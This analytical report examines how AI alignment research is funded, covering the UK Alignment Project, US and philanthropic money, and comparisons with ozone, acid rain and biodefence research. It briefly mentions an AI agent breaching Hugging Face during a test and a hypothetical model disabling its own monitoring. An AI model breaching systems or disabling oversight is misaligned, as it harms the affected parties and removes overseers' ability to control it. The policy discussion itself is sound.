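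### The Alignment Project

Britain has the best-documented public alignment programme. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists grants of up to £1 million per project, £5 million of computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

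The original partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, Amazon and several charities. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders joined. The new partners brought the total to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects won grants, about one in thirteen applications. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

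Some of the winners came from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying incentive theory to the rules AI systems operate under, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, are building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

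The UK AI Security Institute has not opened a second round of *The Alignment Project*. In February 2026 ministers said that it would open in the summer, and in March the institute still expected it to. By August, the institute said on the project's website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason, but a shortage of applicants is very unlikely to have been the cause, since more than 700 were unsuccessful in the first round.

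The institute contributed alignment specialists who could judge proposals and advise the winners, and companies contributed computing power that few universities can afford. The partnership also let national funders support their own researchers within a larger competition. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada used its share to give four Canadian projects C$165,000 each (about US$120,000) for a year.

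OpenAI said it contributed because no company could solve the hardest problems alone. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, said that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The arrangement was also cheap for OpenAI, which paid about $7 million towards a $36 million programme. The British government led the programme, which was now 80 per cent larger than at its launch.

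### Public money elsewhere

The White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation now run AI Forge, in cooperation with the AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency. The programme pays universities to study how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

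Federal spending on using AI is much larger. Between September 2023 and March 2026, agencies committed $7.2 billion under new contracts that mentioned AI, according to *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The Defense Department accounted for nearly 99 per cent of the contracts' potential value. The count excludes university grants, so it can't be used to work out what share of federal AI money goes to safety.

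Other public bodies work mainly on testing and enforcement rather than alignment research. The EU's AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce rules on advanced models in August 2026. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, praises the American and British institutes' testing but describes them and the EU office as small teams that need to grow quickly.

### Alignment and the cost of building AI

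Denford and colleagues cite a projection that world spending on AI will rise from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. For every $100 of that spending, donors give about 3 cents to AI safety in 2025 and 7 cents in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most AI spending buys data centres, chips, software and services, while the safety figure leaves out work inside AI companies. But even if those companies spent ten times as much on safety as all the donors in the table, the total would be under 1 per cent of world AI spending in 2026.

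A fairer test would compare a company's spending on alignment with its spending on other research, counting salaries and computing the same way for both. OpenAI's public pledges allow a rougher comparison. In September 2026 it promised $1 billion to help essential American services defend themselves against cyberattacks, more than a hundred times its contribution to the Alignment Project. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the package includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it may cost OpenAI well below $1 billion. OpenAI's spending on its own alignment researchers is separate from both pledges.

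### The reasons funders gave

| Increase | Status | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026 | Committed, with the rest of 2026 forecast | To act "at the speed the situation demands" |
| Alignment Project launch: £15 million | Pledged, then awarded | Alignment is urgent and under-resourced, and AI already outperforms people in some areas |
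| Alignment Project expansion: £12 million | Pledged, then awarded | Public trust, wider use of AI, and independent research |
| Canada's share: C$1 million | Committed | Economic resilience and Canada's position in AI |
| OpenAI Foundation: over $130 million | In preparation in June 2026 | AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, so safeguards must keep up |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence package: $1 billion | Pledged; not for alignment | Growing AI-enabled cyberattacks |

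The most common reason these funders gave was the speed of AI progress. None of them attributed their funding to a particular scientific finding or to public demand. The British government did appeal to expert opinion, describing in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* a "growing global consensus" that alignment was among the most urgent technical challenges of the era. That overstates the agreement, since only just over half of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey rated the problem that highly.

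Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackled it directly. On this view, public worry matters because worried people may refuse to use AI, even if nobody is campaigning for research. Ministers announced the funding as an international AI summit in India was closing, which may explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the amount.

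Only the cyberdefence pledge was closely connected to an incident. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and OpenAI was under scrutiny when it made the pledge in early September. Coefficient's $352 million in August also followed the breach, but it had already more than doubled its giving in 2025, so the incident cannot explain most of the rise.

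Funding also depends on donors' wealth and willingness to join in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly doubled its grants in 2026 because Moskovitz joined its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn's $34 million was about the same as the fund's total for 2025. Coefficient Giving reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's figure.

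Neither funding nor research has consistently come first. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 with counts of research papers and finds that changes in funding and in researchers' attention usually came years apart.

### Does company money replace public money?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products do what customers ask, and they have the models, staff and computers to work on it. The companies' own representatives reject the argument that taxpayers should therefore spend their money elsewhere. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI risks, accepts that companies invest heavily in model safety. But in *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls for independent institutions to evaluate models and for alignment science that benefits the whole field. He also writes that OpenAI's early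 team thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now consider alignment only one part of the problem.

Company support can also end at short notice, as it did for OpenAI's alignment team in 2024. As of November 2026, the AI Safety Fund had announced no grants that year, and it seems to be winding down. Public money may not be steadier, given what happened to the Alignment Project's second round.

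Much company support also comes as the company's own product. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. In October, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power for British safety and security research that it valued at $250 million over five years, which is more per year than the whole Alignment Project. Credits are useful for running large experiments but much less useful for hiring a mathematician. A company can also value them at a price few customers would pay.

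The Alignment Project's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of its money, and the institute that runs it also tests advanced AI models. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, was on the project's advisory board from the start, months before OpenAI contributed. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) connected the new money with concerns about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. But no single company provided most of the money, outside experts reviewed the proposals, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI influenced which ones were chosen.

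Funders are more likely to influence which questions researchers ask. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and designing systems that do not try. Both goals are central to alignment, and both rest on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable systems. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development and off-switches. AI companies have less reason to fund research that might justify stopping them.

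The problem is more acute for the OpenAI Foundation, because it owns a large stake in the company whose models its grantees may evaluate. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion within a year across all its causes (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). It said its model-safety funding would support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. Outsiders cannot assess how independent that testing is until the foundation names the recipients and discloses its terms.

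Charities partly share this problem. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value, because donors' wealth rises and falls with it. Some funders have tried to stay independent of the companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient said in October that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent, though this rule does not cover its donors' wealth.

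Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI, so a crash in AI shares could cut research budgets quickly. One of the people Chen consulted replied that funding might matter less then. This is reasonable if shares fall because AI progress has slowed, but if the models keep improving, safety researchers would lose their funding while it was still needed.

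## Comparing the cases and applying them to alignment funding

The five histories and the AI record contain five large research budgets. American ozone research in 1975, German forest research in 1983 and private AI safety grants by 2024 all came before experts agreed, or without their ever agreeing. For American acid rain research and for biodefence, the order depends on which agreement and which money one counts.

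### The dates side by side

An asterisk marks a date that historians or specialists dispute, or one that rests on an ambiguous report or an incomplete budget series.

| Risk | Credible warning | Expert agreement | Public concern or demand | Large research budget | Effect of other definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898* | 1930 | Concern from the mid-1970s | None found | A warning date of 1924 leaves the order unchanged |
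| Asbestos cancers | 1935 (lung cancer); 1960 (mesothelioma) | About 1964* | Lawsuits from 1973; concern from the mid-1970s | None found | The formal assessment of 1973 would put agreement level with the lawsuits |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1986 for the forecast; 1988 for observed loss* | Boycott in 1974–75 | Fiscal 1976 | Even the Academy's 1976 reports came after the boycott and the research law |
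| Acid rain, United States | 1967 in Sweden; 1974 in America | 1976–77 in Europe; 1981–83 in North America* | Concern by the late 1970s | 1980 by law; fiscal 1985 by spending* | Money came first only if one uses American agreement and the date of the law |
| Forest death, West Germany | Late 1970s* | Never | Concern from 1981; protest by 1983 | 1983* | No definition puts agreement first |
| Nuclear winter | 1982 | 1985, in part* | Concern from October 1983 | None | If the dispute over smoke counts as substantial dissent, experts never agreed |
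| Natural pandemics | 1989 | 1992 | Concern about bird flu in 2005 | Fiscal 2003, through biodefence* | Leaving out biodefence removes the clearest tenfold rise |
| Bioterrorism | 1990s* | None on likelihood before the attack | Concern from autumn 2001 | Fiscal 2003 | Agreement came first if it only means agreeing that anthrax kills |
| Misaligned AI | 2014* | None by December 2026 | Concern from 2023; no large-scale demand | 2024, from private donors | Agreement came first if the 2023 extinction statement counts; there is no large budget if only public money counts |

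The ozone and German forest cases are the strongest evidence against the strict claim, because no reasonable choice of dates puts expert agreement before public demand in either one. The German budget date is less certain than the date of the protests because nobody has published a figure for earlier spending.

American acid rain is a poor test of the linear model because defensible dates can put either expert agreement or funding first. A defender of the model could date agreement from the 1976 conference in Norway and funding from fiscal 1985, while a critic could date agreement from 1983 and funding from 1980.

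Experts did agree about asbestosis and natural pandemics before the public worried about them. But for a decade, agreement alone brought little money for research on new diseases, and it never brought a large research budget for asbestos.

### What went with large research budgets

The next table compares nine funding episodes, five that produced a large budget and four that did not. A "willing funder" is an agency or donor that wanted to run or pay for the research. The last column shows whether somebody faced a costly rule that a research programme could help postpone.

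| Episode | Prior agreement | Public concern | Focusing event | Willing funder | Open research question | Rule to postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large budget** | | | | | | |
| Ozone, 1975 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US acid rain, 1980–85 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German forests, 1983 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biodefence, 2001–03 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
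| AI safety donors, 2024 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| **No large budget** | | | | | | |
| Asbestos | Yes | Late | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Nuclear winter, 1984–86 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| New diseases, 1992–97 | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pandemic plans, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every case with a large budget had a willing funder, an open question and some public concern. Public concern alone explains little, because it was also present when funding failed. The willing funder is more informative, since asbestos and nuclear winter both lacked one. This reasoning may be circular, because any agency that receives money looks willing afterwards. But NASA was lobbying for the ozone programme months before Congress created it, and the West German agriculture ministry consulted experts on dying trees before *Der Spiegel* ran its series.

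The pandemic plans met five of the six conditions and still failed, so a willing funder and an open question are not enough. The comparison is a little unfair because biodefence research had already grown 27-fold and could hardly grow tenfold again, but Congress still refused most of the new money.

Both episodes in which there was a costly rule to postpone ended in large budgets. This suggests a connection, but there are only two such episodes, both American and less than a decade apart.

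Full agreement came first in three of the four failures, counting asbestos, and in none of the five successes. This doesn't mean that agreement hurts, because agreement on asbestos came with a belief that the remedy was known, and the pandemic plans failed for reasons that had little to do with science.

Organised groups may matter more than general concern. Sarewitz and Pielke argue in *The Neglected Heart of Science Policy* that groups with a stake in the results often decisively influence what scientists study. Their example is the gay rights movement, which changed the course of AIDS research and won faster testing and approval of treatments. Other patients' groups then copied its methods. Sarewitz and Pielke add that such groups don't always know which research would help them most.

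They also cite the common estimate that only about 10 per cent of global biomedical research spending goes to diseases that cause 90 per cent of the world's health problems. The people most affected have little influence over the laboratories. The severity of a harm is therefore a poor guide to its research budget, and nuclear winter fits this pattern well. Alignment has researchers and a few non-profits to lobby for it, but no group equivalent to patients.

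### How much nine episodes can show

Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, and the table contains nine episodes. Many different explanations will fit them equally well.

The cases are also famous, and mostly American. They leave out risks that alarmed a few specialists and then disappeared from view, and risks that specialists agreed on and governments quietly paid to study, because neither kind left histories to consult. If there are many of the second kind, the sample makes expert agreement look less useful than it is.

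The episodes also influenced each other, so the five budgets are not five independent tests. NASA's ozone programme grew partly out of research on the supersonic airliner, and Paul Crutzen helped start the debates over both ozone and nuclear winter.

The order of events also doesn't prove what caused them. The boycott came before NASA's research law, but NASA already wanted the programme, and Congress might have paid for a smaller one anyway.

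A case from outside the sample supports the same conclusion about public demand. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how biologists asked for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in the mid-1970s, when its dangers were still hypothetical. In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its safety guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. Residents wanted oversight before there was proof of harm, but they weren't asking for more research funding, so the case bears only on the first half of the linear model.

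### Does news of expert agreement raise support for action?

Unlike histories, experiments can isolate the effect of expert agreement. Psychologists have run dozens in which some people read that nearly all scientists agree about an issue and others read something unrelated.

The broadest study is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Its 10,527 participants each read one of three randomly assigned messages. A third read a control message, and a third read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The rest read the 97 per cent figure and also that 88 per cent of surveyed experts consider climate change a crisis.

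The table compares the 97 per cent message with the control. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
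| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

People who read the message learned that scientists agree, but their support for government action hardly changed. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.02 moves the average reader from the 50th percentile of support to about the 51st. Telling people that experts also see a crisis made no further difference to their worry or support.

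Participants came largely through social media, and 68 per cent had a degree. Before reading anything, they estimated on average that 85 per cent of scientists agreed, so there was limited room to surprise them. The effects on perceived agreement were larger among people with lower initial estimates. A single message is also a weak stand-in for years of news coverage.

A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food found a similar pattern. Telling people about the scientific consensus had an effect of 0.55 on how much they thought scientists agreed, but only 0.12 on whether they believed the scientific facts.

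An earlier American experiment was more encouraging. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* reports that learning about the consensus changed people's beliefs and worry, which in turn raised support for public action. Researchers in the 27-country study could not test this sequence because they did not measure all the beliefs beforehand. The two results are compatible if the sequence exists but most of the effect is lost at each step.

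The nearest test for AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). In two experiments, messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research by making people more hopeful and favourable towards it. The messages were about beneficial uses of AI, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would pay to prevent harm.

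A more basic difficulty in applying any of this to alignment is that AI researchers have no nearly unanimous view to report. The climate message worked by correcting people's underestimate of such a view. A truthful message about alignment would be that a little over half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 rated the problem very important. Nobody appears to have tested whether that message persuades people or reassures them.

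People can become more worried about a risk without hearing that experts agree on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience and found that 60 per cent of newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the danger after a talk and discussion, and none lowered them. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. The survey included few experts, and its audience had chosen to attend, so it is at most a hint that public concern can rise while specialists' concern falls.

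### How often Congress does what the public wants

Public support would still have to influence Congress. Dialogue Earth cites sociologist Paul Burstein's study of 36 policies for which polls existed. Congress acted in line with public support in only half the cases, and opinion had much more influence when the public opposed a policy than when it supported one.

Studies like this are biased because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent. Burstein, in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), tried to avoid this bias by randomly sampling 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90. He concluded that voters can get their way, but mainly on the few issues they notice. On most proposals, he found so little political activity of any kind that the activity hardly mattered.

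Two larger comparisons give similar or slightly better results. In one, Congress sided with the majority on 55 per cent of 103 prominent bills between 2006 and 2022 that a large national survey had asked about. It passed just over half of the bills that most people supported, but also about four in ten of those that most people opposed. The Senate was the main obstacle to popular bills. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority 66 per cent of the time on laws that opponents had challenged by referendum. This probably understates how well legislators represent voters generally, since people mostly challenge laws they dislike.

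Public opinion may still affect policy even though the two match in only half of the cases. Congress fails to pass most proposals whatever voters think, and politicians drop some ideas they know would be unpopular before anyone writes a bill.

An alignment research budget would probably resemble the obscure proposals in Burstein's sample, since it would cost little by federal standards and few voters would hear of it. A handful of committed officials or legislators could then decide the outcome, as Frank Moss and NASA's managers largely did in 1975, but the budget's obscurity would also make it easy to cut.

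### Five routes to more alignment money

| Route | What opens it | How long the money tends to last | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mandate attached to a disputed programme | An agency or industry wants something that legislators hesitate to allow | Four years for the airliner research; more than a decade for NASA's ozone mandate | The decision comes before the results |
| Compromise in place of regulation | Neither side can win on regulation, and both can accept research | Five to ten years | Research delays the rules and then misses the debate |
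| Surge after an incident | Visible harm, with a plan already written | One or two years for most emergency money; over a decade in a regular budget | Most of the money goes on the response, or on preventing an exact repeat |
| Pooled or compulsory industry fund | Companies fear rules or lawsuits, or a legislature imposes a levy | As long as the threat or the law | The companies influence the questions, or the fund collects money without solving the problem |
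| Philanthropy | A few rich donors become convinced | As long as their wealth and interest | A few people's judgement and investments determine the whole budget |

Military AI is the disputed programme most likely to provide money for alignment research, because the Defense Department dominates federal AI contracts and Congress votes on its budget every year. If Congress had reserved 1 per cent of the $7.2 billion that agencies committed to AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, alignment research would have received $72 million, twice the size of Britain's Alignment Project. Disputes over data centres are less promising, because a developer could not satisfy the protesters by paying for research on how AI systems behave.

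Public support for AI rules is strong enough to make a compromise on research funding possible. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six government measures whether or not they worried about a future AI catastrophe. The measures included compulsory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and federal testing of AI systems for risks. None was a research budget, but opponents of such rules could offer one instead, as opponents of acid rain controls did.

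Alignment research could repeat the history of the acid rain programme, whose final report came too late to inform the law. Congress could reduce that risk by adding a legal trigger like the one in the ozone law of 1977. Such a trigger would be hard to write for AI while specialists disagree about the danger. It would be easier to tie an agency's duty to act to a test result, such as a model repeatedly disabling its own monitoring.

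The harm an incident does is a poor predictor of the response to it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events or groups of events in the history of other technologies. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did harm too small to measure, yet it reinforced the tightening of safety rules, and companies started no new American reactors for decades. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory has led to no significant policy changes, although the pandemic killed millions.

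The list needs some care, because it credits the discovery of the ozone hole with producing the Vienna Convention, which governments had adopted two months before Joseph Farman's team published the discovery. Still, every result on the list is a rule, a treaty, a shutdown or a change in opinion, and none is a research budget. AI Impacts was looking for policies in general, so it may have left research money out. But an AI accident would probably lead to restrictions first. It would lead to research money only if someone had already written a plan for spending it, as Senators Kennedy and Frist had for bioterrorism.

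**An industry fund.** Voluntary funds have been small. The CFC manufacturers' panel spent at least $20 million over many years, and the AI Safety Fund began with about $10 million and now seems to be closing. A compulsory levy of 0.1 per cent on the $2.5 trillion the world is expected to spend on AI in 2026 would raise $2.5 billion, more than donors expect to commit to all AI safety work that year. But no government could collect it worldwide, and companies would resist it.

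A reliable income would not guarantee results either. From 1983 to 2014, American nuclear power companies paid a compulsory fee on their electricity to fund a permanent store for nuclear waste, and the country still has none.

Philanthropy is the only route that has already produced a large budget for AI safety. It doesn't require legislation or an accident, and only a few donors and their advisers have to agree. Donors can also prepare for the other routes by paying people to write research plans and train researchers before a policy window opens. Their money is unlikely to replace public funding permanently, because it comes from so few people and much of their wealth may depend on AI shares.

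Philanthropy is the most likely source of growth in alignment funding over the next year or two. Among the routes to public funding, a compromise over regulation looks more likely than a disputed programme, because the argument over AI rules is already under way. An incident could prompt public funding before either of these, but nobody can plan when one will happen.

### How quickly could the money grow?

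The American acid rain programme offers a rough guide to how quickly a government research budget can rise. If a budget grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

The programme's growth rate is commonly calculated as 49 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, which gives just under six years. But that rate relies on Riordan's date for the first budget figure, $17.4 million. Congress's auditors give an earlier date, which implies slower growth.

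The table applies each rate to the rough estimate that donors gave $140 million to $425 million for alignment research in 2025. Ten times that is $1.4 billion to $4.25 billion a year.

| Basis | Growth a year | Years to grow tenfold | First year at ten times the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riordan's date for the $17.4 million | 49% | 5.8 | 2031 |
| Auditors' figures, before inflation | 40% | 6.8 | 2032 |
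| Auditors' figures, after inflation | 36% | 7.6 | 2033 |

The 36 per cent rate is the fairest comparison, because the tenfold test adjusts for inflation. At that rate, the budget would reach the tenfold level in 2033, the median year in which the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 expected an even chance of AGI. If they are right, much of the money would arrive too late to pay for long projects.

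Donors are expected to commit about 3.3 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. The acid rain programme took four years to achieve roughly the same increase. If the forecast holds, alignment keeps its share of the money, and growth then slows to 36 per cent a year, alignment funding will reach the tenfold level around 2030.

Both calculations probably overestimate funding in later years. Acid rain spending stopped growing in fiscal 1987, and a growth rate taken from the boom years leaves out the plateau that followed. A single year's jump in donations, driven largely by one grant-maker, is an even weaker basis for a forecast.

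### Are there enough researchers?

The average Alignment Project grant was about $600,000. At that size, a budget of $1.4 billion to $4.25 billion a year would pay for roughly 2,300 to 7,100 new grants annually. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the number of applications the project received in its first round.

That overstates the shortage. One call for proposals with a deadline does not reach everyone who could do the work, and larger grants or heavy use of computing power would use the money with fewer people. University College London's survey team found about 100,000 AI researchers to contact. If a few per cent of them moved into the field, it would grow by thousands. In 1975 Moss treated a similar shortage of atmospheric chemists as a reason to start a programme.

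But new people take time to train, and they need jobs after the budget stops growing. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to $27.1 billion in fiscal 2003 (about $27 billion to $47 billion in 2025 dollars). Universities hired scientists and built laboratories, expecting more. Then the budget levelled off while applications kept rising, and young scientists who had trained during the boom had to compete for the money. About three in ten applications for research grants had succeeded during the doubling, but by 2006 only one in five did.

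The NIH absorbed the money itself without much trouble, but its budget grew by only about 15 per cent a year and it could draw on a very large existing workforce. Alignment research would grow at more than twice that rate from a small workforce. Biodefence funding grew at a rate closer to alignment's, and the field could absorb it partly because there were already many microbiologists and secure laboratories used up a lot of money. Critics still expected weak projects to win grants.

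A shortage of experienced supervisors and reviewers may limit alignment research more than a shortage of applicants does. Funders could ease it by paying for training and review a few years before making their largest research grants, and by committing to steadier funding over longer periods. Computing power is easier to add quickly than experienced people. If AI systems can do more of the research, funding could also produce results with fewer new people, but humans would still have to check work done by the kind of system whose reliability is in question.

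### How AI differs from the earlier risks

The most obvious difference is how quickly the problem changes. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and acid builds up in soil over years, so a ten-year programme could study roughly the same problem throughout. An AI model may be out of date before a three-year grant ends, which favours short grants for testing current systems. The case for short grants is weaker for basic research, since how to build a system that accepts correction was an open problem in 2014 and still is.

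AI companies also control the systems that researchers need to study. Anyone with the right instruments could sample the air or a lake, but asbestos manufacturers held many of the health records and could stop scientists from publishing. AI researchers can study openly released models, but they usually need a company's permission to study the most capable ones. A company can refuse permission even to well-funded researchers, so a public programme might need a legal right of access as well as a budget.

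Government control can do similar damage. After the Second World War, the United States classified whole categories of nuclear research by default and gave the government a monopoly over the materials. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the resulting secrecy blocked legitimate research and stifled political debate but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Officials who paid for alignment research mainly for national security reasons might be tempted to impose comparable restrictions.

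Alignment research can make AI more capable or easier to sell, and of its differences from the earlier cases, this one has the fewest precedents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety research and then helped make chatbots popular. Research on ozone chemistry did not improve spray cans. The closest parallel is research on dangerous viruses, which may help prevent or cause a pandemic.

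This overlap makes alignment funding easier to raise, because companies and ministers who want people to use AI have their own reasons to pay. It also makes spending figures harder to interpret, since a company could truthfully report a tenfold rise in alignment spending when most of the money went to making products follow instructions better. Some of the people most worried about AI may also oppose the funding, because they fear it will speed up development of the systems they want to stop.
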